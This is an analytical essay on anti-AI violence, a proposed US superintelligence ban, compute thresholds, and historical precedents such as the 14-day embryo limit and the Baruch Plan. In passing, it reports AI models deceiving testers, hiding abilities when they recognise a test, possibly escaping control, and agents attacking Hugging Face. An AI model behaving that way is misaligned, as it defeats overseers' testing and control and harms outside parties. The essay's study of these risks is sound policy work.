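PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI and rejects breaking the law. Holly Elmore, who runs its American counterpart, said she had expelled two activists who wanted to use civil disobedience (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The two then founded Stop AI. In November 2025, callers told police that one of them, Sam Kirchner, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. He had allegedly assaulted another member of Stop AI during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

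Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a Democratic member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. His eight-year-old son was in the house, but nobody was hurt. Gibson found a note on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers". The week before, officials had approved a data centre that he supported and many of his constituents opposed. The neighbourhood group fighting the project condemned the shooting, according to Mirror Indy (2026). Police called it an isolated, targeted incident, and CBS News reported that month that they had not identified a suspect. The note is good evidence that the shooter opposed data centres, but it contains nothing about superintelligence.

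Sam Altman's home was attacked on 10 April. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI affidavit, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw an incendiary device at the property before dawn and set a gate alight. Less than 90 minutes later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested him there. They say he was carrying a document in which he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, encouraged others to commit similar crimes, listed AI executives and investors, and discussed "our impending extinction".

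Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that under federal law includes incendiary devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) states as fact that he threw the device, but adds that he is presumed innocent. California prosecutors added charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson, with penalties of 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to those two charges on 5 May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

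In June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the accused man's hotel to ask for a late checkout. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they thought she might have helped him, though she had not been charged. On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

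Prosecutors had not proved any of these allegations at trial by the time of that hearing. Surveillance footage may make it fairly easy to establish what happened, but the defence disputes what the accused intended and how far he was in control of himself. Any conclusion about what AI rhetoric does to people would depend on his intent and self-control, which the two sides dispute most.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the accused had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he had posted 34 messages on the group's public forum over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI said he had joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting once the moderators said yes. It also said it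 had removed both its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence.

PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful groups make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. This case gives the argument only mixed support. The moderators kept talk of violence off their forums, but they could not stop the accused from leaving, and he had known of a peaceful outlet for two years without attending an event. The groups may well have restrained other people, whom news reports would not mention. Their members can also raise the alarm. In *You can't trust violence*, a forum user sympathetic to fears of extinction recalls phoning AI companies to warn their security teams about Kirchner.

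In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) sees violence against technology as accelerating. Besides the two April attacks, she cites a foiled plot against a martial-arts event outside the White House. One suspect had been in contact with a group that complained about data centres' water use, among many other things. That is a weak connection to AI, and two attacks in one week with no known link between them are too few to establish a trend.

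### Whether talk of extinction causes violence

After the attack on Altman's home, several commentators blamed people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk could radicalise young, anxious followers even without explicit calls for violence. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the language of the groups that want to pause or stop AI was "out of control" and had always had the potential to cause violence, according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*. Their argument can be set out in three premises:

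1. Prominent people tell a large audience that AI may soon kill everyone.
2. If the stakes are total, any means of preventing this seem justified.
3. In a large enough audience, some people will draw that conclusion and act on it.

The first premise is true, though it does not apply only to campaigners. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. When Sam Altman called for calmer language, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed to earlier statements by him and other AI executives.

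The second premise is logically false. If extinction would be a loss of size *L* and an attack lowers its probability by *d*, the attack's expected benefit is *d* × *L*, which is large only if *d* is positive. If the attack discredits peaceful campaigners or drives research into greater secrecy, *d* is negative, and higher stakes make the attack worse. Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, accepts that humanity's survival is at stake but still argues against private violence and for limits that governments enforce by law. Many people also think that murder is wrong whatever it might achieve. The claim in Dossier's newsletter article *AI doomers built a radical ideology* that the belief puts "no logical ceiling on justified action" is therefore mistaken.

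But the premise is only that any means will *seem* justified, and to some people they do. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes Kirchner's belief that OpenAI would kill "everyone and every living thing on earth". He concluded from this that almost anything he did was justifiable.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis used this kind of reasoning to predict that humanity would divide into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who think the machines might exterminate us. The Terrans would strike before the machines were finished, and the resulting war, late in this century, would kill billions. De Garis saw early that the question would divide people. But he expected two armed camps, and so far most opponents of superintelligence have asked governments to regulate or ban it. If the United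 States and China agreed on limits, his Terrans would have no reason to start a war.

The third premise is almost certainly true, but it is true of nearly any alarming message. If ten million people hear a warning and each independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of responding with violence, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*). The same calculation would apply to warnings about abortion, immigration or the water used by data centres. Critics of extinction rhetoric therefore need to show that it produces more violence than other political language, or that it achieves too little to be worth the risk.

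Defenders reply that the people who believe the warnings overwhelmingly reject violence. The blogger thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writes that almost all the leading voices have condemned it for years, and the Future of Life Institute did so again on the day of the attack. About a sixth of American voters, tens of millions of people, think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone, so the belief by itself predicts very little about what a person will do. But that doesn't rule out the belief as a cause of violence, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

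The peace movement of the 1980s is better evidence that a movement can stay peaceful even when millions of people think that civilisation might end, in their case through nuclear war. But the comparison is imperfect, because it was hard to imagine ending the arms race by killing one engineer. A few famous executives lead the development of AI, and a desperate person might wrongly think that it depended on them.

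Abrams puts more weight on politics. She argues that people may turn to violence when neither government nor industry responds to them, and notes that only 17 per cent of Americans in 2025 trusted the government to do what is right most of the time. Gibson's case fits this account fairly well, because the city had just approved a project over local objections. Her account explains less about why only one opponent fired a gun. She also thinks that apocalyptic language adds urgency, which is compatible with a weaker version of Weiss-Blatt's view. If she is right that people may turn to violence when they are ignored, police monitoring of lawful opposition to data centres, which she reports has already begun, could increase the risk.

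GNET cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't show that fear leads to support for violence, since people who already favour violence may also be more fearful, and supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it. In the Altman case, if the accused was psychotic, ideas about AI may have influenced whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group whose leader came to fear AI and which has been linked to six deaths. But those deaths did not come from attacks on people building AI, so they are weak evidence that fear of AI caused the violence.

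Finally, a warning may be true. If superintelligence might kill everyone, the chance that one listener in ten million will turn violent is hardly a reason for people who know this to keep silent. But the truth of a warning does not excuse every way of giving it. Speakers can state their uncertainty, avoid presenting individual executives as murderers, and explain why violence would fail. Critics of the warnings should likewise not treat everyone who is worried as a potential terrorist. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate people who want to regulate AI with people who want to destroy it.

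### What violence does to the rest of a movement

The radical flank effect is the effect, helpful or harmful, that a movement's extreme faction has on its moderates. In Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, the sociologist Doug McAdam says that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. The description of the moderates stayed the same, but people supported them more when the other group used tactics such as violence or destroying property. Radical aims did not have this effect. The moderates apparently looked more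 reasonable by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

An earlier paper, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Across six experiments, people gave less support to movements that blocked roads, vandalised property or took other extreme action. In five of the six, they also became less favourable to the cause itself. The two sets of findings can both be right, because someone who reads about a firebomb may think better of the peaceful campaigners and worse of their cause. The second reaction matters more to people who need Congress to pass a law.

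None of these experiments concerned AI, and they measured people's opinions soon after they read a short description, not votes or government reactions. The helpful effect also requires people to tell the factions apart, which may be difficult when the groups have names as similar as PauseAI and Stop AI. Some commentators online called the accused a "PauseAI activist" although he had no role in that group.

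Evidence from real elections gives less support to the idea that violence helps a movement. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain kept people off the streets in some places, so he could compare areas that were otherwise alike. He estimated that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. An attack on one executive could have a much smaller effect, because riots involve far more people. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suspects that the field is biased, because few researchers want to publish a paper showing that violent protest works.

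Majorities of Americans still wanted more regulation of AI in polls from autumn 2026, so the April attacks evidently did not destroy support for limits. But without a survey that used the same questions just before and after the attacks, we cannot tell whether they raised or lowered support by a few points.

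## Settling a dispute by drawing a legal line

Most people who want to stop superintelligence want to do it by law, and courts can only enforce a law if they can tell when someone has broken it. A legal line is a limit that people with different moral views can all apply. A Catholic bishop and an embryologist may never agree on what a human embryo is, but they can agree on whether a laboratory has kept one for more than 14 days. Britain, where embryo research never became a party issue, made 14 days its legal limit in 1990.

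### The fourteenth day

In July 1978 an Englishwoman, Lesley Brown, gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body. The technique left clinics with more embryos than their patients needed, and researchers wanted to study the spare ones. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on what the law should allow. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and the embryologist Anne McLaren.

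The members disagreed about when a human life begins to matter morally. In their report of July 1984, they set that question aside and considered how people ought to treat embryos. They observed that people generally wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", whatever their principles. The committee recommended making it a crime to keep a living embryo outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time in a freezer. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four more would have allowed it only on embryos left over from treatment.

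Stopping at about the end of the second week had a biological basis. Around the fifteenth day a faint band of cells, the primitive streak, appears along the future head-to-tail line. Until about then an embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is hard to argue that it is one particular individual. At that stage it also has no nerve cells and cannot feel anything.

The committee could have defended other limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form. The Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has embedded itself in the womb. The British Medical Association favoured 14 days. Warnock liked a limit set in days because anyone can count them, whereas two embryologists might disagree about whether a streak was there.

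Parliament took several years to adopt the idea. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to stop embryo research, which failed only because its opponents used up the debating time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College then set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the 14-day limit. Over the next five years scientists and patients' groups explained to members of Parliament how the research might prevent miscarriages and inherited diseases. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research.

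The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 gave a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the job of enforcing the limit. Researchers need a licence from the authority to use a human embryo, and their work must serve one of the purposes listed in the law. Inspectors can visit their laboratories and read their records. The authority cannot license anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day, even if it has not. Keeping an embryo beyond this limit is punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

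The inspectors and the fixed limit each made up for a weakness in the other. Without inspectors, the public would have had to trust the laboratories to keep to the limit. Because only Parliament could change the limit, the regulator could not extend the research a little at a time, as opponents feared it would.

### When researchers could reach the limit

At least a dozen other countries adopted the 14-day limit in laws or guidelines. For 26 years after the British Act, the limit barely restricted research because scientists could rarely keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about a week. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days, then ended the experiments to stay within the limit. Some bioethicists called for a review of the limit almost immediately.

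In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed its ban on growing human embryos past 14 days and asked for public discussion instead. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British authority backed the same limit in November 2024. The main scientific reason for the extension is that organs begin to form in the third and fourth weeks, when researchers can hardly ever observe a human embryo. After about the fourth week, they can study tissue that women donate after terminations. In 2026 the limit in the British Act was still 14 days.

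Biologists can now also avoid the day count by growing stem cells into structures that resemble embryos, without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel made one that looked much like a 14-day embryo. Such a structure has no day of fertilisation to count from, and it can skip stages that a real embryo goes through. British scientists now follow a voluntary code for these models, in which a committee considers how long each experiment should run.

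The 14-day limit is a weaker precedent than its age suggests. It has lasted 36 years, but scientists have been able to do the experiments it forbids for only about ten of those years.

### Whether the limit is arbitrary

Critics have called the 14-day limit arbitrary since the committee proposed it. They are right that nothing happens to an embryo at the end of the fourteenth day that would justify making research a crime from that moment, but the voting age is arbitrary in the same way. If there are good reasons to stop somewhere between the second and third weeks, it is better to pick one day in that range than to let every laboratory choose its own.

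A more serious complaint is that the limit fits neither side's principles. If an embryo is a person from conception, destroying one on the third day is as wrong as destroying one on the twentieth. The limit comes many weeks too early if moral status depends on being able to feel. Both sides can accept it only because it is better than what they might otherwise get. Opponents of research got a firm limit and a regulator although they had lost the main vote, and scientists got legal protection for nearly everything they could then do.

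A compromise like this lasts as long as both sides prefer it to reopening the argument. Extending the limit to 28 days might bring real medical benefits, but it would also confirm what opponents said in the 1980s, that scientists would ask for more time as soon as they could use it. That could make it harder to win support for the next compromise. On the other hand, if Parliament could never revise the limit, legislators would have to get it right before they knew what the research could achieve.

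### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Most countries have drawn the line at pregnancy. Scientists may edit embryos for research in some places, but nobody may use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found 75 that prohibited this, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it.

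He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, crossed the line anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had altered CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown risks for little benefit. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant known to protect people from HIV, and probably did not affect every cell. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year.

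Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, after finding that his team had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

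In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, perhaps for five years. They included Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. Under their proposal, a country could allow a particular use after that period if it gave public notice, consulted others and judged that its citizens broadly agreed. Other scientists thought that a moratorium would be hard to lift and would not have stopped someone willing to deceive his own hospital. In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. By then, some American start-ups were raising money to work on heritable editing.

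The case shows the risk of relying on a norm just because almost everyone shares it. One small team broke it, and the authorities learned of the pregnancies from the press. The punishment and nearly universal condemnation probably discouraged others, since no one else is publicly known to have produced an edited child in the years that followed. A few such births also do limited harm to the world, however serious they are for the children. But if one breach could be a catastrophe, a law that worked mainly by punishing the first offender would be too late to prevent it.

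### Four tests

The histories of embryo research and genome editing suggest four tests for a legal line:

- **Outsiders can observe a breach.** An inspector can compare an embryo's fertilisation date with the calendar. A pregnancy with an edited embryo looks like any other.
- **People cross it only on purpose.** An embryo reaches its fifteenth day outside the body only if someone keeps it alive, and nobody implants an edited one by accident. Courts can therefore punish a breach without ruining people for bad luck.
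- **It comes before the harm.** Fourteen days is earlier than any nervous system, so a mistake of a day or two would not cause an embryo pain.
- **It stays in a sensible place as techniques improve.** The day count worked until biologists could grow embryos for longer and imitate them without fertilisation.

A good legal line need not pass all four tests perfectly. Whether a weakness matters depends on what happens if someone crosses the line. For superintelligence, the third test is the most important because people might not get a second chance.

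### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in late September 2026, would permanently ban systems with certain abilities and place a temporary pause on systems above a certain size. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, points out that Congress would have to pass another law to undo the ban, whereas the pause would end once the government met its conditions.

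Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they released on 3 September, covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to have them. That definition would also have banned human-level AI. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

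Both halves of the later definition would be hard to apply. "Human performance" could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of late 2026 already meet the first standard on most written tasks, but they clearly do not meet the second. The other half describes what people actually fear, but nobody can safely test directly whether a system could overthrow a government.

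The bill also covers what Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. According to Roll Call, Casar presented this as a ban on systems with these traits. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) instead describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new regulator to watch for.

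The difference matters a great deal for existing products. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back in September, was more deceptive than its predecessor, which implies that the predecessor was deceptive too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would ban. This objection is strong if any trace of deception makes a model illegal, but much weaker if the regulator may order a company to remove the trait first, as the sponsors' release suggests. However, engineers do not yet have a reliable way to remove deception.

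The pause would begin immediately and apply to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Until then, according to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune (adjust a finished model through further training) such a system, or deploy one they had not yet released. Taken literally, these restrictions could stop a company from correcting a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people were already using, so an exception for safety repairs would improve the bill.

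The pause has no fixed end date. If a president who disliked the law refused to nominate a secretary, as might happen, the pause would continue. Delay in American AI policy has usually favoured the companies, but this delay would hurt them and so give them a strong interest in having a working regulator.

Once the department was operating, companies would need a federal charter and would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or shut it down, but the bill would not automatically outlaw every existing chatbot. This resembles the British combination of a statutory limit and a licensing body, except that the American department would write most of its rules after the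 law passed.

The bill's penalties are heavier than Britain's. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking the law. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit property or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve a company permanently. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

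Severe penalties make a vague definition more dangerous. An executive can easily avoid a prison sentence for exceeding a limit on operations, because engineers plan the number of operations before they start. It is harder to know in advance whether a new model will exceed human performance in most domains. Fear of prison might make companies more careful, but it might also lead them to avoid tests that could reveal what they had built. Compulsory testing by outsiders would remove much of that temptation.

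Some workers in the industry nevertheless support the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety campaign group, praised the sponsors in Roll Call but wanted a more measured approach.

### What 10²⁵ operations means

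A compute threshold is a legal limit set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers usually estimate that number with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six.

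A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) therefore reaches the threshold after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10¹³), since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵. A model twice as large would reach it with half as much text. The formula leaves out some computation, especially on very long documents, but it is accurate enough for a company to judge whether a planned training run is near the threshold.

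This makes the threshold very good at catching deliberate, large training runs. A company must decide how many chips to use and for how long, so it can hardly cross the line by accident. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, roughly like the Nvidia chips companies used in 2023. Then 10²⁵ operations take about 290,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, the rent would be about $14 million. An inspector could check the bills and the chips' records. But a company could also use 1,000 chips for about ten months, which would be much harder to notice from outside.

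The number is low by the standards of 2026. Meta reported that Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. The pause would therefore stop work on all the most advanced systems, but also on systems no more powerful than some that people have used for years. That gives a wide margin of safety, but most of the paused systems would be far from superintelligence.

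The threshold also misses capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests although it was well under the line that GPT-4 had crossed. (Someone who wrongly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and put it over the line, so a law needs to specify the counting method.)

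Other gains do not show up in the training total either. A company can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, or by having many copies work together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. It can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, so that the small model gains abilities without most of the computation that produced them. A rule could count the larger model's operations too, but an inspector would have to know where the training text came from.

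The most difficult problem is that training methods keep improving. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a threshold meant to catch the same ability would have to fall by about 65 per cent a year. After four years, or six halvings, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have fallen to about 1.6 × 10²³. Renting the computing power for a training run of that size would cost about $220,000 at the same prices, instead of $14 million. The regulator would then have to supervise university departments and small firms as well as a few very large companies.

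The bill would let the secretary adjust the number every year, so it could follow the technology more closely than the British day limit has. But a secretary under pressure from the industry could also raise it. A 2025 bill, summarised by Congress Docket, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and lets the energy secretary propose another definition, which Congress would have to approve. That protects the limit from a secretary who favours the industry, but every correction would face the delays that have already stalled AI legislation.

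### Limits on what a system can do

A capability-based limit applies to systems based on what they can do, however many operations it took to train them. It could cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's if the model became dangerous, and it would exempt a huge model that only forecast the weather. It would also remain sensible as training methods improved, because a system that can help an amateur make a virus is equally dangerous whether it took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations to train.

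Such a limit does badly on the other criteria. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they could cross the line by accident, and a system that could escape human control might do so before anyone had finished testing it. A model may also hide an ability if it recognises a test, and results depend on who does the testing, since outsiders sometimes get a model to do much more than its makers did.

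Legislators can use the two kinds of limit for different purposes. Under the European Union's AI Act, the same 10²⁵ operations create a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the regulators, test the model and report serious incidents, but it may keep training. A threshold that only triggers scrutiny can be fairly crude, since catching a harmless model results in some paperwork. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the result would be a halt of unknown length, so mistakes in setting the number matter far more.

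Regulators could also require tests during training. If a company had to stop for a test each time the total number of operations used to train a model grew fourfold, a run going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations would stop at 4 × 10²⁵, 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 6.4 × 10²⁶. Each stopping point would be easy to observe and impossible to pass by accident, but the decision to continue would depend on what the model could do. The size of the steps would be as arbitrary as Warnock's 14-day limit, and the regulator would need to shorten them if dangerous abilities began to appear suddenly between tests.

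## International control of a dangerous technology

A law like the one Sanders and Casar propose would bind only companies in the United States. Americans would still be exposed to a superintelligence built elsewhere, and American companies would complain that they had stopped for nothing. International control puts a technology under an international body or under verified limits that states share.

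International control can take several forms. Under international ownership, governments hand the dangerous work to a common body and stop doing it themselves. Under inspected limits, each government keeps its own programme but accepts a ceiling that others can check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they scrapped their medium-range missiles after 1987. Non-proliferation lets the states that already have a technology keep it, while the others promise not to acquire it. Governments have tried the last two on nuclear weapons, but international ownership never got beyond a proposal.

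### The plan to own the atom

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer and, as chairman, David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. In March they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

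The consultants first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but rejected it. Mining uranium, refining it and making it into material for a chain reaction involve much the same work whether the goal is electricity or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people as well as read instruments. The experts capable of doing this well would find it dreary. Every government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

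The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to make inspection easier by creating an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous activities itself, from mining to making bomb material. Governments and companies could still carry out safe activities, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Inspectors would not have to determine what an enrichment plant was for, because anyone else who ran one would be in violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would alert the others, which would still have plants on theirs.

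All this depended on atomic energy requiring uranium, as the consultants believed it did. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, they wrote, the problem would be "vastly more difficult". They also believed that the authority could supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that this is impossible.

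### How Baruch changed it

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch kept the international authority the consultants had proposed but added punishment for violations. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan five days later.

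| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | International authority | International authority | No one may make bombs, but there is no international owner |
| Who mines uranium | The authority | Mostly private industry, under supervision | Not covered |
| Punishment | Left open | Fixed penalties and no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
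| When the American bombs go | At a late stage, to be negotiated | Once the control system is working | Within three months |

Zaidi and Dafoe also criticise the order of Baruch's steps. An early survey of uranium would have shown the Americans what the Soviet Union had, and they could then have pulled out after giving up very little. But the consultants had also wanted the authority to start with raw materials, and had promised Americans that the United States would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed at any point. Baruch made the order stricter by having the United States keep its bombs until the whole system, including punishments, was working. Both versions reassured Congress with arrangements that were bound to worry the Soviet Union.

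### Why it failed

At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The Soviet Union probably would have rejected Baruch's plan even without his attack on the veto, which is the simplest explanation for the plan's failure, because Moscow had better reasons to refuse. Still, the veto was certainly a bad issue to take a stand on. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could stop it only by threatening war, and they could do that without a UN vote. The United States would therefore have given up little by dropping the demand.

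One issue in the talks on international control of atomic energy was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits. The United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

Inspection was another obstacle to international control. Any inspectors who could assure Washington that there was no secret Soviet bomb programme would also learn where the Soviet mines and laboratories were, and American bombers could then attack them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. This was a practical military concern for Stalin, although ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* calls the power that countries give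 up in arms control largely symbolic.

Stalin may not have wanted an agreement on any terms. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. In late 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled him that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it contained no international control. Stalin then approved an offer of permanent control with special inspection bodies. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses their cables to argue that the two men probably wanted a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan, but he warns that the care they took does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

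The United States was not much keener on international control than the Soviet Union. American officials wanted the bomb as a defence against the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected their country to be the only one with it for years. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviet Union had similar motives.

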